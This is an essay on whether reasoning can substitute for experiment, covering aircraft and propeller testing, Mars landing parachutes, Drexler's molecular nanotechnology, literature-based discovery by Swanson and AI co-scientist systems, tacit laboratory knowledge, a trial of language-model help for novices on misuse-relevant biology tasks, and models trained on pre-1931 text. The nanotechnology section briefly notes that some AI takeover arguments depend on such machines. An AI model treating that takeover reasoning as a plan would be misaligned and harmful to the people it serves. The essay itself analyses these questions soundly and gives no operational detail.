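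The Wright brothers decided to measure lift themselves. They mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a freely turning bicycle wheel, fixed it to the front of a bicycle, and rode through Dayton to make a wind. The results confirmed that the existing lift tables were wrong for their wings, but the conditions were hard to control, so they built a wind tunnel. In the last months of 1901 they measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees, about 900 combinations in all. The glider they designed from these figures flew well, and they made nearly a thousand glides with it in the autumn of 1902.

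Good measurements then let the Wright brothers skip some tests. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. They had no time for a long series of experiments, so they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral and argued about the theory for months, sometimes until each had adopted the other's view. They then designed their first propellers entirely by calculation, relying on their wind tunnel tables. Wright and Wright report that these propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

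### Testing in place of theory

People can also build useful machines with very little theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't analyse the limits of such engines until 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then engineers had been improving steam engines for more than a century, mostly by trial and error.

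Trying things can be systematic. From 1916 to 1926 William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University. The first stage, which Durand describes in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, covered 48 models. The pair combined two blade outlines, two widths and two shapes of blade face, and made each of the eight combinations with six arrangements of twist. They needed only small models because propellers of the same shape but different sizes behave in much the same way if this ratio is the same:

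forward speed / (turns per second × diameter)

Durand and Lesley eventually tested 125 propellers. Aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*).

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian of technology, later used these tests as a case study of what he saw as a distinct engineering method. An engineer varies each feature of a device in turn and measures the performance, which gives usable design data without a theory that explains them. The engineer still has to know which features matter and how to get from the model to the full-size device. In later flight tests, full-size propellers were less efficient than Durand and Lesley's models, probably because the full-size propellers' tips moved faster.

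A theory of propellers existed by then. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley checked its simplest form against 80 of their models. They divided each blade into short sections, measured the lift and drag of each section's shape in another wind tunnel, and added up the forces. The calculated power was wrong by an average of 7.6%. It was too high in 147 cases and too low in 153, so no single correction would have fixed the errors. They concluded that the theory in this form was good enough only for rough estimates and comparisons.

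Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes a similar experience of his own from the late 1940s, when he tested triangular wings in a supersonic wind tunnel. A new theory predicted that moving the thickest part of the wing forward would greatly reduce drag. But when his team built one wing with its thickest part halfway back and another with it a fifth of the way back, the second had more drag than the first.

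The theory left out friction. To see where friction was higher, Vincenti's team coated both wings with glycerin and ran the tunnel until part of the coating dried. Glycerin dries faster where the air next to the wing is turbulent, and turbulent air also causes more friction. The flow was smooth over about three quarters of the first wing but only a quarter of the second. The change in shape that reduced the drag covered by the theory had increased the drag from friction. The team had known that friction would add some drag, but nobody could reliably predict where the flow would turn turbulent.

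### When first attempts succeed

Engineers get many things right the first time. Most bridges are one of a kind, and hardly any fall down. Engineers know the strength of steel and roughly how heavy traffic gets, and they make bridges considerably stronger than that traffic requires. But designs can fail when they go beyond past experience. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which was unusually light and narrow, twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the oscillations it could cause in the deck.

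Computer chips are another favourable case, because engineers can simulate them in great detail with software that they have checked against earlier chips. Even so, the first chip made was ready for production in only 14% of the projects in a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group. The most common problems are mistakes in a chip's logic, so better reasoning could probably remove many of them.

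The landing of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars in August 2012 is a more impressive success. The rover weighed 900 kilograms, too much for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. A parachute slowed Curiosity, and then a hovering platform with rocket engines lowered it to the ground on cords. NASA couldn't rehearse the whole landing on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air is far thicker. The landing worked the first time, about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of the target area.

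The complete system was new, but its parts and the conditions it would meet were mostly familiar to the engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The parachute was a bigger version of a type that others had tested at high altitude in 1972 for the Viking landers. The team checked its strength in a wind tunnel and tested the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet. They also simulated the descent thousands of times, using earlier missions' data on the Martian atmosphere.

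The same laboratory then designed a parachute that was further from what it knew, about 30 metres across and meant for heavier loads. Ground tests at low speed suggested that it would be strong enough. In 2014 it tore apart in a supersonic test high above the Pacific, and a stronger version tore in 2015. Before landing the next rover, Perseverance, NASA tested that rover's parachute at supersonic speed on three rocket flights. The engineers were highly skilled and had excellent simulations, but nobody could calculate accurately enough how a large sheet of fabric behaves as it opens in a supersonic wind.

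### Molecular nanotechnology

Drexler's own subject is much more disputed. Since the 1980s he has argued that people could build machines the size of large molecules, which would make products by putting reactive molecules exactly where they are needed. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives the detailed calculations. His proposal has attracted attention partly because some arguments about AI takeover rely on such machines being possible.

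His argument begins with living cells. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, already join amino acids in an order that genes specify, so nature permits programmable construction at this scale. Drexler proposed going beyond biology with stiff, diamond-like machines that would work in a vacuum. An obvious worry is that heat makes everything at this scale shake. For a molecular arm, the typical error in position is

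error = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the error is 0.02 nanometres. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the arm could usually hit the right atom.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, made two objections in 2001. He argued first that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and the fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the fat fingers problem. His second objection, the sticky fingers problem, was that atoms would bond to the fingers and stay stuck.

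Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. Enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers, yet they bring molecules together in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do this, but said that enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon. He asked what kind of chemistry would work in Drexler's dry machines. Drexler answered mostly by citing his own book.

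Drexler's argument about fingers seems stronger than Smalley's, but Smalley also asked a good question about chemistry that calculation alone hasn't answered. Drexler showed that an arm could hold a molecule steady, but whether the molecule then bonds as intended depends on the behaviour of its electrons. Real surfaces sometimes rearrange themselves in ways that less computationally demanding methods miss. There is also no large archive of measured results for these reactions comparable to the one that made AlphaFold possible. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such machines, and recommended experiments.

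Since then, laboratories have demonstrated some of the pieces:

- **Moving atoms.** In 2008 researchers in Japan and Spain used the tip of a microscope to swap single tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature.
- **Building in sequence.** In 2013 a team in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order. This took about 36 hours, while a bacterial ribosome adds many amino acids every second.
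- **Designing proteins.** Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins would be a first step towards molecular machinery. Biochemists can now design many proteins that fold as intended, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

No published work seems to show a machine like the ones in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, which would build solid objects by placing molecules one after another. Few groups have tried to build one, and the lack of a working machine isn't evidence that it's impossible. But Drexler's case is weaker than Tsiolkovsky's, which rested on the conservation of momentum and one measured quantity of heat. To be confident that Drexler's machines would work, an engineer would need to know the outcomes of many reactions that nobody has carried out.

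### How long would capable AI need?

People who expect AI to transform the world quickly often assume that a large population of very capable systems would soon invent nanotechnology, fast spacecraft and much else. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult each of these technologies is. The group proposes that some researchers should estimate this for one technology at a time:

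1. Choose a technology and define it exactly. One of its examples is a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they can use.
3. Estimate how long the AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

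Epoch AI argues that we can usefully estimate what a superintelligence could develop without predicting what it would think of. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop something in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. Concluding that the expert-level systems couldn't develop it is less informative, since smarter systems might find a way that experts would miss, but it would at least show what people disagree about.

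Epoch AI knows of only one public example of this kind of work. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build, and calculated that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double it in weeks.

Epoch AI also admits that it chose Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as illustrations, and that the record might look much worse if people could see all the failures. Fusion power is one case that would make it look worse. In 1951 the American physicist Lyman Spitzer designed a device to hold hot gas in a magnetic field until its nuclei fused, and by 1954 his group had drawn up plans for a full-size power station. They had calculated how slowly the gas would leak out if collisions between its particles were the only cause. In experiments, turbulence made it leak far faster. Spitzer was right that fusion in a magnetic field is possible, but more than seventy years later there is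 still no fusion power station.

The amount of testing will often be the hardest thing to estimate in Epoch AI's third step. For the F-1 engine, it would be useful to know how many of the 2,000 tests a better theorist could have avoided, and how quickly the test stands could have run the rest. If an AI system thought a thousand times faster than an engineer, it could plan the next test almost at once, but somebody would still have to build the engine and fire it.

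## How much undiscovered knowledge lies in published results?

A reasoner who can't run new experiments can still look for conclusions that nobody has drawn from published results. There may be many, because scientists publish millions of papers a year and each scientist reads very few of them, mostly in one field. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, used the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published facts nobody has put together.

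### Fish oil and cold fingers

In the simplest case, one group of papers links A to B and another group links B to C. If nobody has read both, nobody has noticed that A might affect C.

Swanson's first example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold, so that the skin turns white or blue and hurts. He noticed that researchers studying fish oil and researchers studying Raynaud's had been writing about the same three things:

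| B | What fish oil does (A to B) | What doctors saw in Raynaud's patients (B to C) |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the blood | Makes blood flow more easily | Blood is often unusually thick |
| Platelets, the cells that start clots | Makes them less likely to clump | Platelets clump more readily |
| Blood vessels | Makes them less likely to tighten | Vessels tighten too readily |

Swanson, who had no medical training and had done no experiments, inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He then checked the citations and found that researchers studying fish oil and researchers studying Raynaud's almost never cited each other.

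The conclusion was only a good guess. Thick blood might be a side effect of Raynaud's rather than a cause, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter.

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah described a trial of fish oil in 32 patients at Albany Medical College in New York State. Each patient took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, assigned at random, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew which. The doctors then tried to bring on attacks with cold. Among patients who had Raynaud's without any underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable about 12% of the time. Blood pressure in the fingers also held up better in the cold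 with fish oil. The trial was encouraging but small, and patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't clearly benefit.

In a 1989 letter, Swanson presented the trial as support for his main point, that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. That seems fair, although Kremer was already testing fish oil on people with rheumatoid arthritis, so the Albany group may have had the idea without Swanson.

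Swanson's second well-known case was magnesium and migraine. In 1988 he listed eleven indirect connections between them. For example, drugs that block calcium from entering cells can prevent migraines, and magnesium also blocks calcium. Two German trials published in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, magnesium did no better than the placebo.

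Both of Swanson's proposals were therefore worth testing, but he had chosen them carefully from a huge number of possible connections. Suppose a database covers 20,000 topics and each is linked to 100 others. Each topic then joins 4,950 pairs of its neighbours, which makes 99 million routes from an A through a B to a C. Most are useless, because topics such as inflammation are connected to nearly everything. Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser wrote software to list the routes, but a person still had to judge which ones made sense. Language models can now do much of this work.

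### Google's co-scientist and the missing tails

The best-known test of this ability involves Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language model agents. Jones (2025), in *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists?*, explains that some agents propose ideas while others criticise, rank, combine and improve them. A scientist types in a goal and optional background, and gets back a report that can be hundreds of pages long.

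Microbiologists at Imperial College London, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, tried the system on a problem about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect, usually one species or a few close relatives.

The Imperial team studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread in a similar way and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI has genes for a head but none for a tail, so it has to use the tail of a phage. That should limit it to the few hosts the phage can infect, but the team had found the same cf-PICIs in many species.

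After years of experiments, the team found that cf-PICIs leave the cell as heads without tails, then pick up tails that other phages have left outside. Because the tails come from different phages, cf-PICIs can enter different species of bacteria.

This result was still unpublished when the team asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team chose a question it had already answered because testing a new idea could have taken years. The system could search the web, papers and databases, and it also had documents the team supplied.

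The system returned five explanations within two days. The top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages, which lets them infect more species. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés suspected that somebody had got into his computer, and emailed Google to check. Google confirmed that the system hadn't seen the unpublished work. Penadés later said that the other four explanations also made sense, and that his team was now investigating one it had never thought of.

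The main objection is that the team had given the system much of the answer. One of the background documents was the team's own 2023 paper, which reported that cf-PICIs steal tails from phages. The paper lacked the idea that the tails could come from outside the cell; the researchers had assumed that a cf-PICI could use only tails made in the cell it was leaving. Penadés accepts most of the objection. He told reporters that everything was already published, but in different pieces, and Jones quotes him as saying that the system "made an obvious correlation". He still counts the idea as a successful new hypothesis.

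This looks very much like one of Swanson's cases. The 2023 paper linked cf-PICIs to stolen tails, and any textbook links tails to the species a phage can infect. Together, these findings suggest that a cf-PICI that can use more kinds of tails could reach more species. Experts had missed this small step because of an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

It wasn't obvious to other AI systems either. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) compared the co-scientist with other language models in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a microbial ecologist's blog post about the work, reports that seven other systems, including OpenAI's deep research tool and DeepSeek-R1, had the same information and none proposed anything about heads and tails. But those systems took minutes while the co-scientist took days, and all seven are now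 old. The blogger also thinks the co-scientist's hypotheses read more like directions for research than precise claims that an experiment could refute.

Comparing the system's two days with the team's ten years, as popular accounts often do, exaggerates the saving, because the team spent much of that time establishing that the explanation was right, while the system only proposed it. Having the idea at the start would have helped, but a team that didn't know the answer would have had five plausible ideas to test. One success on a question chosen because it had a known answer also can't show how often the system is right.

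### Proposals that worked in the laboratory

A better test is a question nobody has answered yet. Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. His results appeared in 2025 and again in the full account of the system published in Nature in 2026.

In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz said he used a single, carefully prepared prompt. In it, he told the system to concentrate on chemical changes that alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, and described the small clumps of human liver tissue he would use for testing. The system suggested three drugs and Peltz chose two others. Two of the system's drugs reduced scarring and encouraged liver cells to regrow, while neither of his did.

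This shows that the system found two useful candidates in the literature, but not that it chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five drugs were going to work, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time. Researchers disagree about how original the two candidates were. Peltz found only two papers connecting the most promising one, a cancer drug called vorinostat, with liver fibrosis. But Jones quotes another liver researcher, Shuang Wang, who called the suggestions "pretty common sense". Researchers had reported as early as 1999 that a drug of the same type suppressed scar-forming liver cells from rats.

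Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, goes a step further. It searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age, and proposed that the disease might slow down if certain cells at the back of the eye cleared away debris better. It also suggested drugs that might help. People tested some of these on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more. One of its later suggestions was ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The drug made the cells take in more debris. Nature published this work in 2026 as well.

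Both systems started with existing drugs, which suits this method because researchers have usually published their effects in the body. However, the tests were on cells and tissue, and most drugs that pass such tests later fail in patients. Proposing ideas is also now much quicker than testing them, so untested ideas are accumulating.

Google DeepMind says that making these systems cautious tends to make them suggest things people already know, but pushing them to be original leads to more mistakes. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the co-scientist project, warns that one invented claim on page 10 of a report can make the whole report worthless.

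### Results that are wrong or missing

Even a system that never invents anything has to rely on papers that may be wrong. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm the findings of 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with only six. A public project that finished in 2021 repeated 50 experiments from 23 cancer papers, and the effects were typically 85% smaller than the original ones.

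Errors matter more when a conclusion depends on several papers. If each published link has a 50% chance of being right, a chain from A through B to C has a 25% chance. Three separate chains are much better, since the chance that at least one holds is

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

Swanson's proposal was good partly because he had three chains between fish oil and Raynaud's. But this calculation assumes the chains fail independently, and they won't if the researchers all made the same mistake.

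A good reasoner can partly tell which published results are reliable. In one study, psychologists bet on which of their field's published results would hold up when others repeated the experiments, and the market prices correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes. Small samples and surprising claims are warning signs, and a language model can look for them in every paper it reads.

Missing results are harder to allow for. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the records of the US drug regulator, which sees all the trials that companies register with it:

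| Regulator's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read every published trial would have found 48 successes out of 51, or 94%. The regulator counted 38 successes out of 74 trials, or 51%. Statistical methods can sometimes reveal that results are missing from a literature, but they can only roughly estimate what those results were.

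Failed experiments are also useful. Chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a model on almost 4,000 attempts to make crystals, many of them failures recorded only in old laboratory notebooks where no one else could use them. When they tried to make new crystals, the conditions the model recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists. Few fields have an archive of results like the one AlphaFold was trained on.

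### What the instructions leave out

The team behind the 2021 cancer project had hoped to repeat 193 experiments. None of the original papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to plan the work without asking the authors. Some missing details, such as the dose of a drug, would have been easy to write down. But scientists also rely on tacit knowledge, which they may not know they have.

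In the classic study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked at how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. Earlier gas lasers worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the current jumped through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with very short pulses of current that ran across the laser instead of along it, and announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser in early 1970.

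The laser was neither large nor expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from.

He found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was growing quickly. People succeeded after visiting a laboratory that had a working laser, telephoning it or hiring someone from it. Even after visits, many laboratories failed, asked more questions and tried again. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

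Collins's examples suggest several reasons for this. Some scientists held things back from competitors. One said he always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But often the people with working lasers didn't know what made the lasers work. One inventor had four theories that contradicted one another. In another case, an experienced visitor happened to notice that a laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant.

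The written information could also mislead. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found it impossible to make. Meanwhile, another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the first British group could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the second.

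Later instructions were much better. One article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Even so, an American laboratory using it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements.

An editorial in Nature gives a stranger example. Russian physicists had measured how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating when it hangs from a thread, and Western physicists couldn't match their results. The Russians had mentioned greasing the thread, but not where the grease came from. After years of trying different lubricants, the Western physicists found that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

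Written knowledge may still be enough in some cases. Collins accepts that somebody could reinvent the laser without instructions, and two laboratories in Britain and France independently built an advanced version within about six months of the Canadians, but they did it by experimenting. A very good reasoner might have worked out from physics that the transformer mattered or that rough electrodes would do, but it is much harder to see how anyone could have deduced the role of the physicist's nose.

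AI developers are trying to get more of this knowledge into writing. Google DeepMind describes "skills", which are text files describing how a particular scientist does a task, for an AI agent to use. It also suggests giving agents access to old laboratory notebooks. Both should help with things that scientists know but haven't bothered to publish, though neither will help with things they do without realising it.

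### Beginners with a language model

Language models may also help people acquire practical skills. They do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests don't measure how well they help someone work at a bench. Earlier trials of hands-on work were brief or had no more than ten participants.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to complete a series of biology tasks relevant to concerns about misuse. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025. The only training covered safety and how to use language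 models.

Very few people in either group finished the core set of tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. The data are consistent with the models having any effect from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

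Partial progress is more informative. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language model group completed the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The models most likely helped people a little, mostly to get started and to get further.

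The participants used the models heavily, averaging 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded pictures. But the models often got technical details wrong, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. During the trial, people with language models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Today's models are considerably better than those of mid-2025 and would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Someone with laboratory training might also have got more out of the older models. But both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. Videos let beginners watch someone else do the work, which is a little like visiting another laboratory.

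## Can an AI system rediscover relativity from older knowledge?

Any good language model can explain general relativity, because its training text includes thousands of explanations. Asking it to derive the theory therefore proves very little, since nobody could tell whether it was reasoning or remembering. To avoid this problem, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He made the proposal at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. He sees it as a test of whether an AI system has general intelligence.

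General relativity is a good test because Einstein didn't need any new experiments between 1911 and 1915. The facts and mathematics he used were already in print, so a model that reached the theory from them would show that the published record was enough to derive it.

But a 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle, which links gravity with acceleration, in a review article in 1907, so the model could read it there. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity. A test of whether a machine could have the original idea needs a cutoff before 1907.

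### A more careful version

In May 2026 a group of five researchers proposed a stricter procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit the design of their system and explain how they train it.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew just before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it later, but it can't use any other outside knowledge.
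3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
4. The system can ask for experimental results. Experts provide them if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them.

The attempt ends when the system says it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better. This test lets the system reason with experiments that it asks others to run, whereas Hassabis's proposal uses only the existing record.

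The rule about wrong answers seems too strict. Einstein would have failed it, because he published a wrong version of general relativity in 1913 and defended it for about two years. The group also hasn't settled how much time and computing power a system should get, or how many discoveries it would have to reproduce.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has made the most direct attempt so far. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described to the model observations that puzzled physicists at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the lift thought experiment that had helped Einstein.

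The model mostly failed. It occasionally produced something interesting. One output described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets, but the model didn't develop the idea. 张 reports that it usually imitated the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text contained 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call it the largest model of this kind they know of. They list Hla's model, Machina Mirabilis, among the others, so it is presumably smaller.

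Talkie can't take Hassabis's test, because people had written a great deal about relativity by 1931. Its makers want to see whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines, but have not yet reported an attempt. They did test whether talkie could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, from a few examples. It solved some problems when it had 100 tries at each, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

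Levine and colleagues tested how much of talkie's weakness came from its training text by training a model of the same design on modern web text, with the same amount of computing. The modern model did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

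One difficulty is that later knowledge leaks into the training text. Libraries record the wrong date for some documents, and old books often have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such material, but their model, talkie, can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws.

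A single sentence leaked from later writing could give away much of the answer on relativity. For example, the introduction to a reprint of Newton might mention that Einstein later explained gravity as the curvature of space and time.

Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, its developers first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers, and trained it on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, the smaller version began to answer in the style of internet lists. A modern judge that rated correct physics more highly could unintentionally steer a model towards relativity in the same way.

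The other difficulty is that there isn't much old text. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly sixty times as many as talkie. Researchers often estimate the computing used in training as

6 × parameters × tokens

which gives about 2 × 10²² operations for talkie. That is about a fifteenth of the figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and roughly a thousandth of outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023.

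The old text also contains errors, because software has to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI scanning tools make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. Their collection is also almost entirely in English, while Einstein published his early papers in German and learned the mathematics of curved space from work in German and French. A model trained only on English would miss much of what he read.

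A model might rediscover relativity only because later physics leaked into its training data, or fail because there was too little older text to train on. Testers could at least check whether the model can solve ordinary problems from a textbook of 1900. If it can't, we can't infer anything about its originality from its failure to find relativity.

### Learning to predict orbits

Historical discoveries can't properly test the most capable models, because the answers are already in their training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to get around this by rewriting famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a model might still recognise them. It is safer to use laws that are not in the model's training data.

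In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network only on the positions of the planets. It learned to predict orbits very accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

The team then gave the network a few examples of the force on a planet at different points in its orbit and had it predict the force elsewhere. A network that had learned something like Newton's law should need very few examples, because the law leaves few possibilities open. But this network's predictions were poor. When the team searched for a formula that matched them, they got nonsensical formulas that differed between groups of solar systems.

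This shows that good predictions don't prove that a network has found the underlying law. But little in the training data required this network to find one. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict the path of a single planet around a sun, so the network could predict perfectly without representing force. Newton looked further because he wanted one law to cover planets, the Moon, the tides and falling objects.

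*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks at why the network failed. It was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and had trained on 20 billion tokens. When researchers redesigned the network to predict positions as continuous numbers and trained it on slightly noisy data, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and it developed internal quantities that matched Newton's forces.

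So the original failure wasn't a limit on what this kind of network can learn. But the researchers had helped the network by building in an important physical principle, that what happens next depends only on the present state, not on the distant past.

### Worlds with different physics

Two studies in the summer of 2026 tested much stronger models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used three sets of physical laws that differ from the real ones. In the first, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) rather than mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

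Each model read 10 to 12 everyday-language descriptions of events. It then had to work out the rules, state them precisely, use them to predict new cases, and check its work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only its own earlier answers. Zhang ran 15 trials in each world, using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To pass, a model had to get through the first three stages.

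| World | Trials passed |
|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 |

In Decay World the models nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they had gone back to using real physics. The simpler F = mv world shows how this can happen. In that world, if a steady force pushes an object for twice as long, the object goes twice as far. In the real world, starting from rest and without friction, it goes four times as far. A model that went back to real physics would correctly predict that the object goes farther, but would give the distance as four times instead of twice.

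The models were also bad at catching their own mistakes, which would be a serious weakness in a theorist. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model's own review found none.

Zhang's models had to work with the observations they were given. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) let models run experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system in which copies of a language model do different jobs. One explores, one proposes hypotheses, one chooses which to test, and one runs the experiment. Another condenses the records when they get too long.

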